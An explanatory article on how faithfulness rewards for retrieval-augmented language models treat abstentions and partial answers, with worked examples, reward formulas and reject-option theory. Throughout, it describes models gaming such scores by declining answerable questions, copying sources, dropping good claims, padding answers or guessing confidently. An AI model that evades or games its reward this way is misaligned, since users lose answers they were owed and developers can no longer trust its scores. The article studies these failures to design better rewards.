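# How faithfulness rewards should treat abstention and partial answers

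## What are faithfulness rewards, abstentions and partial answers?

A faithfulness reward is a training score for language models. It measures how much of an answer the supplied source passages support, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers want such a score because search engines and assistants now write answers from retrieved documents, and those answers often contain statements that the documents do not support. But a model can raise its score without becoming more reliable by writing less, writing more vaguely, copying a source word for word, or declining to answer. Some of these responses waste the reader's time and others are what a careful expert would give, so a reward should credit them only in some cases.

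### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks how much tax is due on a lottery prize in California. The question adapts one from *Copying Is Not Grounding* by Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), who trained models on faithfulness rewards. The two passages below condense the longer one their models received.

- Passage 1: California does not tax prizes from its own state lottery, but it does tax prizes from lotteries in other places.
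- Passage 2: On cash prizes above $5,000, the lottery withholds 25% or 33% for federal tax, depending on the winner's tax documents.

Here are five possible responses.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The state takes no tax from California Lottery prizes. Prizes from lotteries elsewhere are taxable in California. If a cash prize exceeds $5,000, the lottery holds back 25% or 33% for federal tax, and the winner's tax documents decide which. |
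| Full answer with an extra claim | The same three sentences, and then: The top federal income tax rate is 37%. |
| One-sentence answer | The state takes no tax from California Lottery prizes. |
| Copied answer | Passage 1, word for word. |
| Declining answer | The sources do not say. |

The full answer serves the asker best. Everything in it comes from the passages, and it covers state tax, prizes from elsewhere and federal withholding. The 37% sentence costs some faithfulness, since neither passage mentions that rate, though plenty of readers would be glad to have it. The one-sentence answer and the copied answer contain nothing unsupported, so on faithfulness alone they equal the full answer, and they leave the winner to find out about federal withholding when the cheque arrives. The declining answer makes no claim about tax that could turn out to be unsupported. It is also wrong, because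 the passages contain the answer. (Two of the models that Pham and colleagues trained did decline the original question.)

So faithfulness differs from helpfulness, which depends on how much of the question a response answers. A score that measures only support cannot rank a full answer above a fragment of it.

### From passages to a score

The setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A retriever searches a document collection for the passages that best match a question, a template combines the question and passages into one prompt, and a language model answers from that prompt. A question is answerable when the retrieved passages contain the answer, but they may not. Existing RAG datasets consist mostly of answerable questions, so *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training RAG models to answer or abstain, replaces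 the supporting passages in half of its training examples with distracting ones.

Scoring methods first split an answer into pieces. Some use claims, which are single statements that can be checked on their own. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes Amelia Earhart as an American aviator born on July 24, 1897. The sentence combines her nationality, profession and date of birth, and a model may be sure of the first two but unsure of the third. Their method prompts a language model to split such sentences into claims. Pham and colleagues skip this step and score whole sentences, which takes less computation but is harsher. If the date is wrong, the entire Earhart sentence fails, while a claim-level score would still give credit for the rest.

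Next comes the checker, a model that judges whether the passages support a piece. The one that Pham and colleagues use returns a probability of support for each sentence, and a sentence counts as supported when that probability reaches 0.5. The reward is then the share of supported sentences:

R = (number of supported sentences) / (number of sentences)

The full answer with the extra claim has four sentences, three of them supported, so R = 0.75.

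Checkers make mistakes. Pham and colleagues split long passages into chunks and score each sentence by the highest probability of support from any single chunk, so a sentence that joins facts from two distant chunks can fail even if the passages together support it. Against human labels, the checker behind their reward reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75 (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, where guessing gives 0.5). The hardest cases are answers that slightly overstate the source. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) found that models given a passage saying many job sites prohibit bots answered with a flat "no". He labelled 30 parts of such answers by hand without seeing the verdicts of two judge models, which agreed with him on 20 and 22. Most of the disagreements were over whether an otherwise good answer had added something. One untrained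 model in the lottery example made the same kind of error when it wrote that California does not tax lottery winnings, leaving out that this applies only to the state's own lottery.

### Supported is not the same as true

An answer is faithful if the given passages support it, and factual if it is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate test for each. An answer fails the faithfulness test if the reference text does not support at least one of its claims. It fails the factuality test if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date, name or number is untrue. The tests agree on a correct answer with no added detail, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They disagree on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which fails the faithfulness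 test but passes the factuality test.

The 37% sentence is an example of that last case, because it is true but unfaithful. The lottery example also contains the reverse, since a response that repeats the 25% from passage 2 is faithful but out of date. Congress cut tax rates in a 2017 law, and the usual federal withholding on large lottery prizes has been 24% since 2018.

The case for training a model for support rather than truth is that a reader can check a supported claim against its source. If the model mixes in facts from memory, even correct ones, the reader can't tell which sentences came from the documents. In a field like immigration advice, a figure the model states confidently from memory may be years old. Mohammadi therefore counts an added claim as a fault even when it is true.

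A factuality reward estimates whether claims are true by checking them against evidence looked up after the model has answered. Goren and colleagues, for instance, evaluate each claim with an agent that searches Wikipedia; on 500 hand-labelled claims, its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.91. If the agent finds no evidence for a claim, it marks the claim as unsupported, just as a faithfulness checker would. In practice, the two kinds of reward therefore differ mainly in which evidence the checker may use. AI researchers also use "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense, to mean that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer, as the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) records.

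### Abstention and refusal

An abstention is a response, such as "I don't know" or "The sources do not say", that gives no answer because the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable one. The evidence may be missing, the question may rest on a false premise or leave out something essential, or the subject may lie beyond what the model learned. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention more widely as any refusal to answer, including refusals to help with something harmful. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart. The narrower sense is the useful one for faithfulness, because a model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know the answer. Mohammadi scores safety refusals separately because counting them as withholding would make a model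 that refused more often look more careful about its evidence.

Hedged guesses are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues would call "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" a partial abstention, while Mohammadi calls it a claim because a hedge does not cancel what follows it. Zhao and colleagues train their model to give a similar kind of answer. When the passages fall short, the model should say so and may then offer a best guess from memory, which their reward leaves unscored. Mohammadi's reading seems right for a faithfulness reward, because the words after "but" are a checkable statement that no passage supports. If the reward ignored them, a model could make any claim after a disclaimer without penalty.

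### Four kinds of partial answer

A partial answer gives less than the question asked for, so whether an answer is partial depends on the question. If the asker had wanted only the state tax on a California Lottery prize, the one-sentence answer would be complete.

The simplest way to give less is to make fewer claims, as in the one-sentence answer or a biography of Earhart that leaves out her date of birth.

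A model can also keep the claim and make it less specific. Earhart's birthday could become "in July 1897", then "in 1897", and finally be left out. For every claim whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold, Goren and colleagues generate a series of less specific versions and pick the most specific one that meets the threshold. Their example is Google's chatbot Bard, which in 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. A response saying only that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been both true and informative.

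A response can also offer a set of candidates, such as "the standard federal rate is 24% or 25%". (The full answer's "25% or 33%" is not such a set, because the passage gives both rates and the condition that decides between them.) In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to a question and keep those whose confidence clears a threshold. They set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the set contains a right answer with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee is limited because no threshold can produce a set with a right answer if none of the samples is right. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model writes all its candidates in one response, and the training reward is based on how many of them are valid.

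Finally, a response can answer part of a question and state which part it cannot answer. Mohammadi describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether a foreign degree qualifies, what English score the course requires, and whether a grade average is high enough. The assistant's material covers only the first two. A good response answers those and states that it cannot answer the third. Abstaining on the whole question would withhold two good answers, and answering all of it would require inventing the third.

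Any of these four, and abstention too, can be evasion, which means abstaining or answering in part when the model could have given a fuller supported answer. Evasion can't be identified from the wording of a response alone. "The sources do not say" would become correct if the two lottery passages were replaced with two about Texas. To call a response evasive, one has to know what the passages contain and what the model was able to do with them, and the second is much harder to observe.

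### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model so that the better ones become more likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in the experiments of Pham and colleagues) and compares them with each other. Each response receives an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

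advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

As a group, the first four lottery responses have a mean reward of 0.9375 and a standard deviation of about 0.108. The group excludes the response that declines to answer, because formulas differ on what reward it earns.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | +0.58 |
| Full answer with an extra claim | 0.75 | −1.73 |
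| One-sentence answer | 1 | +0.58 |
| Copied answer | 1 | +0.58 |

GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage. Training therefore discourages the three sound sentences in the second response along with the unsupported one, and reinforces the copied answer as much as the full answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards, so the four advantages would be the same if the extra claim had lowered the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.25. Some researchers drop the division for this or other reasons, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026); the advantages here would then be +0.0625 and −0.1875. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So once the model stops adding the 37% sentence, it learns nothing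 more about lottery tax from this reward.

Training usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the one that training started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also show that the policy with the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* and Pham and colleagues both set β to 0.04. At that strength, if the starting model finds two responses equally likely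 and one scores 1 while the other scores 0.75, the best policy prefers the first by exp(6.25), or about 500 to 1. If both responses score 1, it keeps the starting model's odds between them. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so real training need not end up at this exact point, but the formula shows that the penalty can preserve an existing habit of writing full answers but cannot create one.

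Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this formula. It needs no sampling during training. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, marks one of each pair as preferred, and trains the model to minimise

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where w is the preferred response, l the other one, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the other, measured against where each of them started. Pham and colleagues form their pairs by reward, with the higher R as the preferred response. On the lottery question, that rule can place the full answer above the answer with the extra claim, and it can place the one-sentence answer there just as well. It never yields a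 pair in which the full answer beats the one-sentence answer, because both score 1.

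## What does a faithfulness score pay for saying little or nothing?

For the response "The sources do not say", supported claims divided by all claims is 0/0, so the developer has to decide how to score it. They can score it 1 because it contains nothing unsupported, score it 0 because it contains nothing supported, or leave it out. If the five lottery responses form one GRPO group, this choice changes the advantages of all of them.

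| Response | Abstention counts as 1 | Abstention counts as 0 | Abstention left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | +0.50 | +0.65 | +0.58 |
| Full answer with an extra claim | −2.00 | 0.00 | −1.73 |
| One-sentence answer | +0.50 | +0.65 | +0.58 |
| Copied answer | +0.50 | +0.65 | +0.58 |
| Declining answer | +0.50 | −1.94 | none |

If the abstention scores 1, training reinforces declining as strongly as the full answer, even though the passages contain the answer. If it scores 0, training discourages declining, but the group's mean also drops to exactly 0.75. That is the score of the answer with the 37% sentence, so training no longer discourages that unsupported sentence. Leaving the abstention out gives the model no direct signal about declining.

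With the two Texas passages, the right response is "The sources do not say," and an invented answer about California scores 0. If abstentions also score 0, the reward does not favor the honest response over the invented one. (Copying a Texas passage word for word would score 1, higher than either.) So no fixed value for 0/0 suits both sets of passages.

The choice of how to score abstentions also distorts test scores. Suppose a model scores 1 on two questions out of ten and 0.7 on the other eight, for an average of 0.76. If it abstains on those eight instead, its average rises to 1 when abstentions count as 1 or are left out, and falls to 0.2 when they count as 0. Leaving abstentions out favors a model that answers only easy questions as much as giving abstentions full marks does, unless the test also reports coverage, the share of questions the model answered.

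### What common tools do with an abstention

Ragas is a widely used open-source library for evaluating RAG systems. Ragas' *Faithfulness* defines its score as the ratio of supported claims to all claims and does not cover answers that contain no claims. The library has sometimes returned "NaN" ("not a number"). When a user, aldrinjenson (2024), reported this as a bug in *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, a developer replied that it was deliberate for answers such as "sorry not possible", which aren't unfaithful and so should not get a score. A log in the same thread shows that this happened because the prompt used to extract claims with the judge model included a worked example in which a refusal yields an empty list.

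But other users in the thread got NaN for real answers. One of them traced the NaN to a judge model that kept generating text after its list of claims, adding made-up questions and answers. So a NaN could mean either an abstention or a malfunctioning judge, and an average that skips NaNs leaves out both cases.

Ragas reaches 0/0 only if the judge model extracts no claims from the response. Mohammadi ran a 2026 version of Ragas on 20 hand-labelled responses, none of them a pure refusal. Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, along with advice and arithmetic on figures from the supplied material. Every response scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims, and no cut-off separated those five from the rest. He considers such a metric unsuitable where withholding is correct, but he does not call this a fault in Ragas, which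 measures whether a response stays within its context.

A faithfulness score that counts an abstention as an unsupported claim would do damage as a training reward, because it would teach the model to hide gaps in its material. Suppose an admissions assistant's material covers a student's first two questions but not the third, which is about grades. If the assistant makes two supported claims and says "I don't have that information", it scores 2/3. It also scores 2/3 if it invents a grade requirement, and it scores 1 if it silently skips the grades question.

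Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, recommends telling the judge that statements of inability are not claims. This raises the honest answer's score back to 1, but an answer made up only of such statements has no claims to count, so its score is again 0/0. Counting sentences instead of claims avoids the division by zero, since "The sources do not say" is a sentence, but the checker must then decide whether a passage can support a statement about what is missing from it.

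Developers often pair faithfulness with a relevance score, which penalizes abstentions more heavily. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* describes the usual method: a language model reads only the answer and writes three questions that the answer might address, and the tool measures how closely they resemble the real question. An answer that covers half the question loses points because the reconstructed questions are too narrow. Evalite's *Answer Relevancy* gives noncommittal answers such as "I don't know" a score of 0. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reuses Ragas' prompt text, does the same if the model flags all its reconstructions as noncommittal. This penalty applies equally to a model that dodges an answerable question and one that correctly reports a gap in the sources.

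DeepEval, another popular library, tests each claim more loosely. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* divides "truthful" claims by all claims, and a claim is truthful if it contradicts nothing in the context. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, an unofficial version for the programming language Elixir, explicitly states that claims the context neither supports nor contradicts count in the answer's favour. The 37% sentence in the lottery example passes under that definition, so the answer containing it scores 1 instead of 0.75. (DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about this, since its FAQ states that a true claim absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful.) The default settings also accept ambiguous claims, so a model could raise its score by being vague. DeepEval gives no rule for an answer with no claims, but it offers a mode in which a judge model considers, among other things, whether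 the context supports every claim and whether any claim contradicts it. An empty answer trivially passes both of these tests, which carry three quarters of the weight.

*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, handles the problem more sensibly. It first runs a separate judge that detects "I don't know" responses with over 97% accuracy. For these, it discards the Ragas score and looks up whether the question was answerable. Abstaining scores 1 if the question was unanswerable and 0 if the passages held all or part of the answer. Attempting an unanswerable question scores 0, and every other response keeps its ordinary score. This moves the score in the right direction in both the California and the Texas cases, but only because the benchmark's creators labelled each question in advance.

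### Five claims, added one at a time

Leaving out claims affects a faithfulness score, and abstention is the extreme case. Suppose a model could answer a question with up to five claims, and the chances that the passages support them are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It adds them in that order and can stop at any point. The table gives the expected score at each stopping point under five formulas, where T is the number of claims made and F is the number supported. The best stopping point is in bold.

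| Claims made | Precision, F/T | Smoothed precision, F/(T+1) | F1 with a target of 5 | Sum of +1 and −1 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | **0.95** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | **0.66** | 0.66 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | **0.72** | **2.5** | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 2.1 | 0.12 |

The facts and the checker are the same in every column, yet the best answer ranges from silence to four claims.

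Precision, the ordinary faithfulness ratio, is highest with a single claim. If an answer has n claims, with S of them supported on average, adding a claim that has probability p of being supported changes the expected ratio from S/n to (S + p)/(n + 1). This raises the ratio only if p is greater than S/n, the current average. If the first claim is 95% likely to be supported, adding a second that is 90% likely lowers the expected score, even though most readers would happily accept the second claim.

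If an answer's claims have an average 0.4 chance of being supported, adding one with a 0.5 chance raises its expected precision. A claim's effect on the score depends on the other claims in the answer, so precision pushes a careful model to cut good material and a careless one to add doubtful material.

A sum removes that dependence. If a supported claim scores +1 and an unsupported one scores −1, a claim with probability p of being supported adds 2p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.5. The fourth claim is above that threshold and the fifth is not, whatever else the answer contains. A larger penalty for unsupported claims would raise the threshold equally for every claim.

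*Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which tests whether RAG models can determine when to rely on their sources, scores whole questions the same way, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Refusing every question scores 0, which is supposed to stop models from gaming the score by abstaining. That works only for a model that would otherwise score above 0. A model that gets 40% of the questions right scores −0.2 per question if it answers them all, so it would score higher by refusing them all. Whether that counts as gaming is debatable, since a reader who loses as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer would be better off without such a model.

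Smoothed precision behaves partly like a ratio and partly like a sum. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses F/(T+1) as one part of a training reward, with the 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The 1 also counts as one extra unsupported claim in every answer, so saying nothing scores 0 and the first claim is always worth making. After that, a claim is worth making only if its probability of being supported is higher than the current smoothed score. That score is 0.66 after three claims, so the fourth, at 0.6, falls just short.

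Smoothing has less effect as answers get longer, and long answers score almost the same as they would under plain precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that one correct fact and fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, although fifty are much harder to produce. With smoothing, they score 0.5 and 0.98, but a hundred correct facts score only 0.01 higher than fifty.

All-or-nothing scoring favors silence most strongly. If the five verdicts are independent, the chance that an answer contains no error is the product of its claims' probabilities, so each uncertain claim lowers it. Silence is therefore the best response unless the model is certain of every claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use such a reward, giving 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They rely on the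 KL penalty, rather than the reward, to preserve correct answers. Their test is also milder than the one in the last column of the table, because it accepts claims that the documents don't mention.

An all-or-nothing score can instead give credit only for an answer. The main correctness score in *RefusalBench* (2025), a benchmark for selective refusal, is 1 only if the response passes an eligibility test and the relevant passages support every claim. A model that refuses an answerable question gets 0. Applied to the five claims, a condition like this would move the best stopping point from silence to one claim, assuming one claim is enough to be eligible, and adding a second would never raise the score.

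### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Researchers who measure the factuality of long answers ran into the same problem early on, and their remedies are now standard. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore check each claim for factuality rather than faithfulness, but the arithmetic is the same as for a faithfulness score.

FActScore, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), came first. They tested models on short biographies and measured precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. They averaged precision over only the prompts that a model answered, and separately reported the share of prompts it answered. Their released code also penalizes short answers by multiplying precision by exp(1 − 10/T) when the number of facts, T, is ten or fewer.

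That penalty is very steep. For the five-claim example it gives 0.0001 for one claim, 0.18 for four and 0.26 for all five, so the fifth claim is now worth making even though it is probably wrong. Even a fifth claim that was certain to be false would raise the score from 0.18 to 0.24, and each further false claim up to the tenth would raise it again. The penalty rarely matters when comparing systems that all write full paragraphs, but in a training reward for short answers it would encourage padding.

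In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which checks each claim through Google Search, and with it a score called F1@K. K is the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. Recall is F/K, capped at 1, and the score combines it with precision:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0, and so does an empty answer. As long as F is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2F/(T + K), and a claim is worth adding if its probability of being supported is more than half the current score. The fifth claim in the example falls just short, because its probability is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.36. The score never exceeds 1, so the threshold never exceeds 0.5. Until the answer has K supported claims, F1@K is therefore at least as tolerant of doubtful claims as a score that adds 1 for each supported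 claim and subtracts 1 for each unsupported one. After that, recall stops growing and the score depends only on precision.

The weak point is K, the target number of claims, because the result depends heavily on it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to calculate true recall, because nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question. K stands in for that list. In the example, the highest-scoring answer has three claims when K is three, four when K is five, and all five when K is seven, including the one that the passages probably don't support.

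Changing K can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Wei and colleagues reported results at K = 64, the median number of facts in the models' responses, and at K = 178, the maximum. At K = 64, an answer with 60 supported claims and no errors scores 0.97, while one with 100 supported claims and 25 errors scores 0.89. At K = 178, the longer answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.50. Neither target would make sense for the lottery question, whose full answer makes three supported claims and would score 0.09 at K = 64.

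VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, also 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could verify, so advice and opinion no longer count. It sets K separately for each dataset, at the median number of claims that the tested models produced. This works better when one dataset requires essays and another requires short answers. But every question within a dataset still has the same target, and K now depends on which models are compared, so adding a few long-winded models lowers the recall of the others.

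The counted facts may be irrelevant to the question whatever the value of K. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question with the same Wikipedia article. It would make many true claims, so it would score well on precision and on any count of supported facts.

A reference answer, where one exists, deals with both problems. Ragas has a separate metric, FactualCorrectness, that compares a response's claims with those in a reference text. It reports F1 by default, and a setting shifts the weight towards precision or recall. If the full lottery answer is the reference and each sentence counts as one claim, the full answer scores 1, the answer with the 37% sentence scores 0.86 and the one-sentence answer scores 0.5. A lottery winner would rank them in roughly the same order. But someone has to write a complete reference for every question. And when the passages are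 about Texas, the correct reference is an abstention, which contains no claims, so an abstaining model's precision and recall are both 0/0.

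## What is an abstention worth in reject-option theory?

Counting claims doesn't produce a score for an answer that contains none, so a developer who wants to score abstentions has to choose the score. Reject-option theory, which covers how to choose it, dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters. It applies to any system that can either answer or decline.

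### Chow's rule

When print is worn or equipment is noisy, a reading machine may be unable to tell a 3 from an 8. It can guess, or it can reject the character and leave it for a person. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to every outcome in advance, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimum rejection rule and how its error rate and rejection rate depend on each other.

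For question answering, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns a points, where a may be negative. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

An abstention earns a whatever the truth is. Answering therefore has the higher expected score when p(1 + λ) − λ is greater than a, which means

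p > t*, where t* = (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

When λ = 1, the answer threshold t* is 0.25 if an abstention loses half a point (a = −0.5), 0.5 if it earns nothing, and 0.75 if it earns half a point. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, answering earns 0.2 points on average. The model should therefore answer if abstaining earns nothing or loses points, and abstain if abstaining earns 0.5.

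If an abstention earns as much as a correct answer, the threshold is 1 and no uncertain answer is worth giving. If it loses as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) points out that when the value of an abstention falls outside that range, the best system rejects either everything or nothing.

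Faithfulness scores tend to give abstentions either 1 or 0. If a supported answer scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, giving abstentions 1 sets the threshold for answering at 1, and giving them 0 sets it at 0. This is why neither value worked for both the California and the Texas passages. A score of 0.5 would rank a supported answer about California above "The sources do not say", and would rank that response above an invented answer when the passages are about Texas. But a copied Texas passage would still score 1. Chow's rule helps only if a "correct" answer must both be supported and answer the question.

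A designer seems to have three payoffs to choose, but only one number affects the decision. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs raises every response equally, and multiplying them all by the same positive number stretches every gap in proportion. Neither changes which response is best. These payoffs, for instance, all set the threshold at 0.75:

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
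| 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Adding 3 to each payoff in the top row and dividing by 4 gives the middle row. Doubling the middle row and subtracting 1 gives the bottom row. The best decision is therefore the same whether a developer punishes errors or rewards abstentions. GRPO's advantages are also the same if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, scale matters when training includes a KL penalty, because the top row spreads the rewards four times as widely as the middle one, which weakens the penalty relative to the rewards.

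### Choosing a coverage instead of a price

Sometimes nobody can say how heavily to penalize an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Setting the penalty there would mean deciding how many needless handovers are as bad as one crash. Chow's 1957 paper had already offered a way to avoid such decisions, which is to fix the rejection rate and minimize the error rate.

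The modern version uses two quantities that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define for any system with a reject option. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss over those cases. If every error counts equally, then

selective risk = (number of wrong answers) / (number of questions answered)

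Suppose a model faces ten questions, and its best answers have probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.2 of being right. With λ = 1, the abstention reward determines how many of these questions the model should answer, starting with the one it is most likely to get right.

| Abstention reward (a) | Answer threshold (t*) | Questions answered | Coverage | Expected selective risk |
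|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 80% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 40% | 12.5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the model's risk-coverage curve. The curve shows what the model can do at every level of caution, but the developer still has to pick a point on it. The developer can set a penalty for abstaining, require a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk, or cap selective risk and maximize coverage.

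Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all these formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. The system finds its best answer, gives it if the expected loss is below some threshold, and abstains if the expected loss is above it. Exactly at the threshold, the system may have to randomize to hit its target. In the example, an abstention reward of 0, a required coverage of 60% and a 20% cap on selective risk all lead the system to answer the same six questions.

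The formulations lead to different decisions when the set of questions changes. Suppose someone adds two questions that the model is certain to get right. With a fixed value for abstaining, the threshold stays at 0.5, so the model still abstains on the question where its chance of being right is 0.45. With a 20% cap on selective risk, it can now answer that question too, because the nine answers together have an expected error rate of 19.4%. Precision over claims has the same fault, because easy claims offset doubtful ones. A cap on the average error rate also does little to limit the risk of any single answer. Even before the easy questions are added, the sixth answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

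Selective risk is also undefined (0/0) for a model that abstains on everything, because there are no answers to average over. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a system can trivially avoid all errors by rejecting every input. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, they also construct data on which any method that guarantees no errors must reject everything, even though a perfect classifier of that type exists.

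Capping selective risk can work well in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv took trained image classifiers with a confidence score for each prediction, and used labelled images to search for the lowest confidence threshold that would keep selective risk under a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier got about 6.5% of images wrong when it labelled all of them. With a 1% limit, it labelled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

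How much each abstention improves accuracy depends on how well the confidence score ranks the predictions. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on the larger ImageNet collection at 60% coverage. The classifier's highest output value gave an error rate of 10%, while a score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network gave more than 20%. A reward that values abstention correctly therefore can't make up for a confidence score that doesn't identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

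### What the theory assumes

Chow's analysis assumes that the probabilities are known, but a language model has only estimates, which may be too high. Suppose a model estimates that it is 80% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers. It then loses an average of 0.6 points per question, while abstaining would have lost nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener report other researchers' argument that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimates contain errors.

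The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, though, because it depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If the threshold is 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A coverage target requires even less, since the model only has to rank its answers from most to least reliable. Ranking is less demanding than calibration (in which answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) and may be more realistic for language models.

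The basic rule also assumes that each question gets one answer that is either right or wrong. An answer with four supported claims and one unsupported claim doesn't fit either category. Franc and colleagues describe a generalization in which an answer can have any loss, and the system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. This extends the theory to longer answers, but someone must first decide how much credit a partial answer should earn, such as one with an unsupported claim in five.

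Finally, the formula uses one value of a for every question, but this is easy to change. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that depends on the input x, where an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0. The system abstains when the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − c(x), so each question has its own threshold. It is harder to drop the assumption that an abstention costs the same however many came before it. A user may accept one "I don't know" but leave after the fifth, and a rule applied to each question separately can't account for that.

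### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Here both λ and a are 0, so the answer threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains when unsure.

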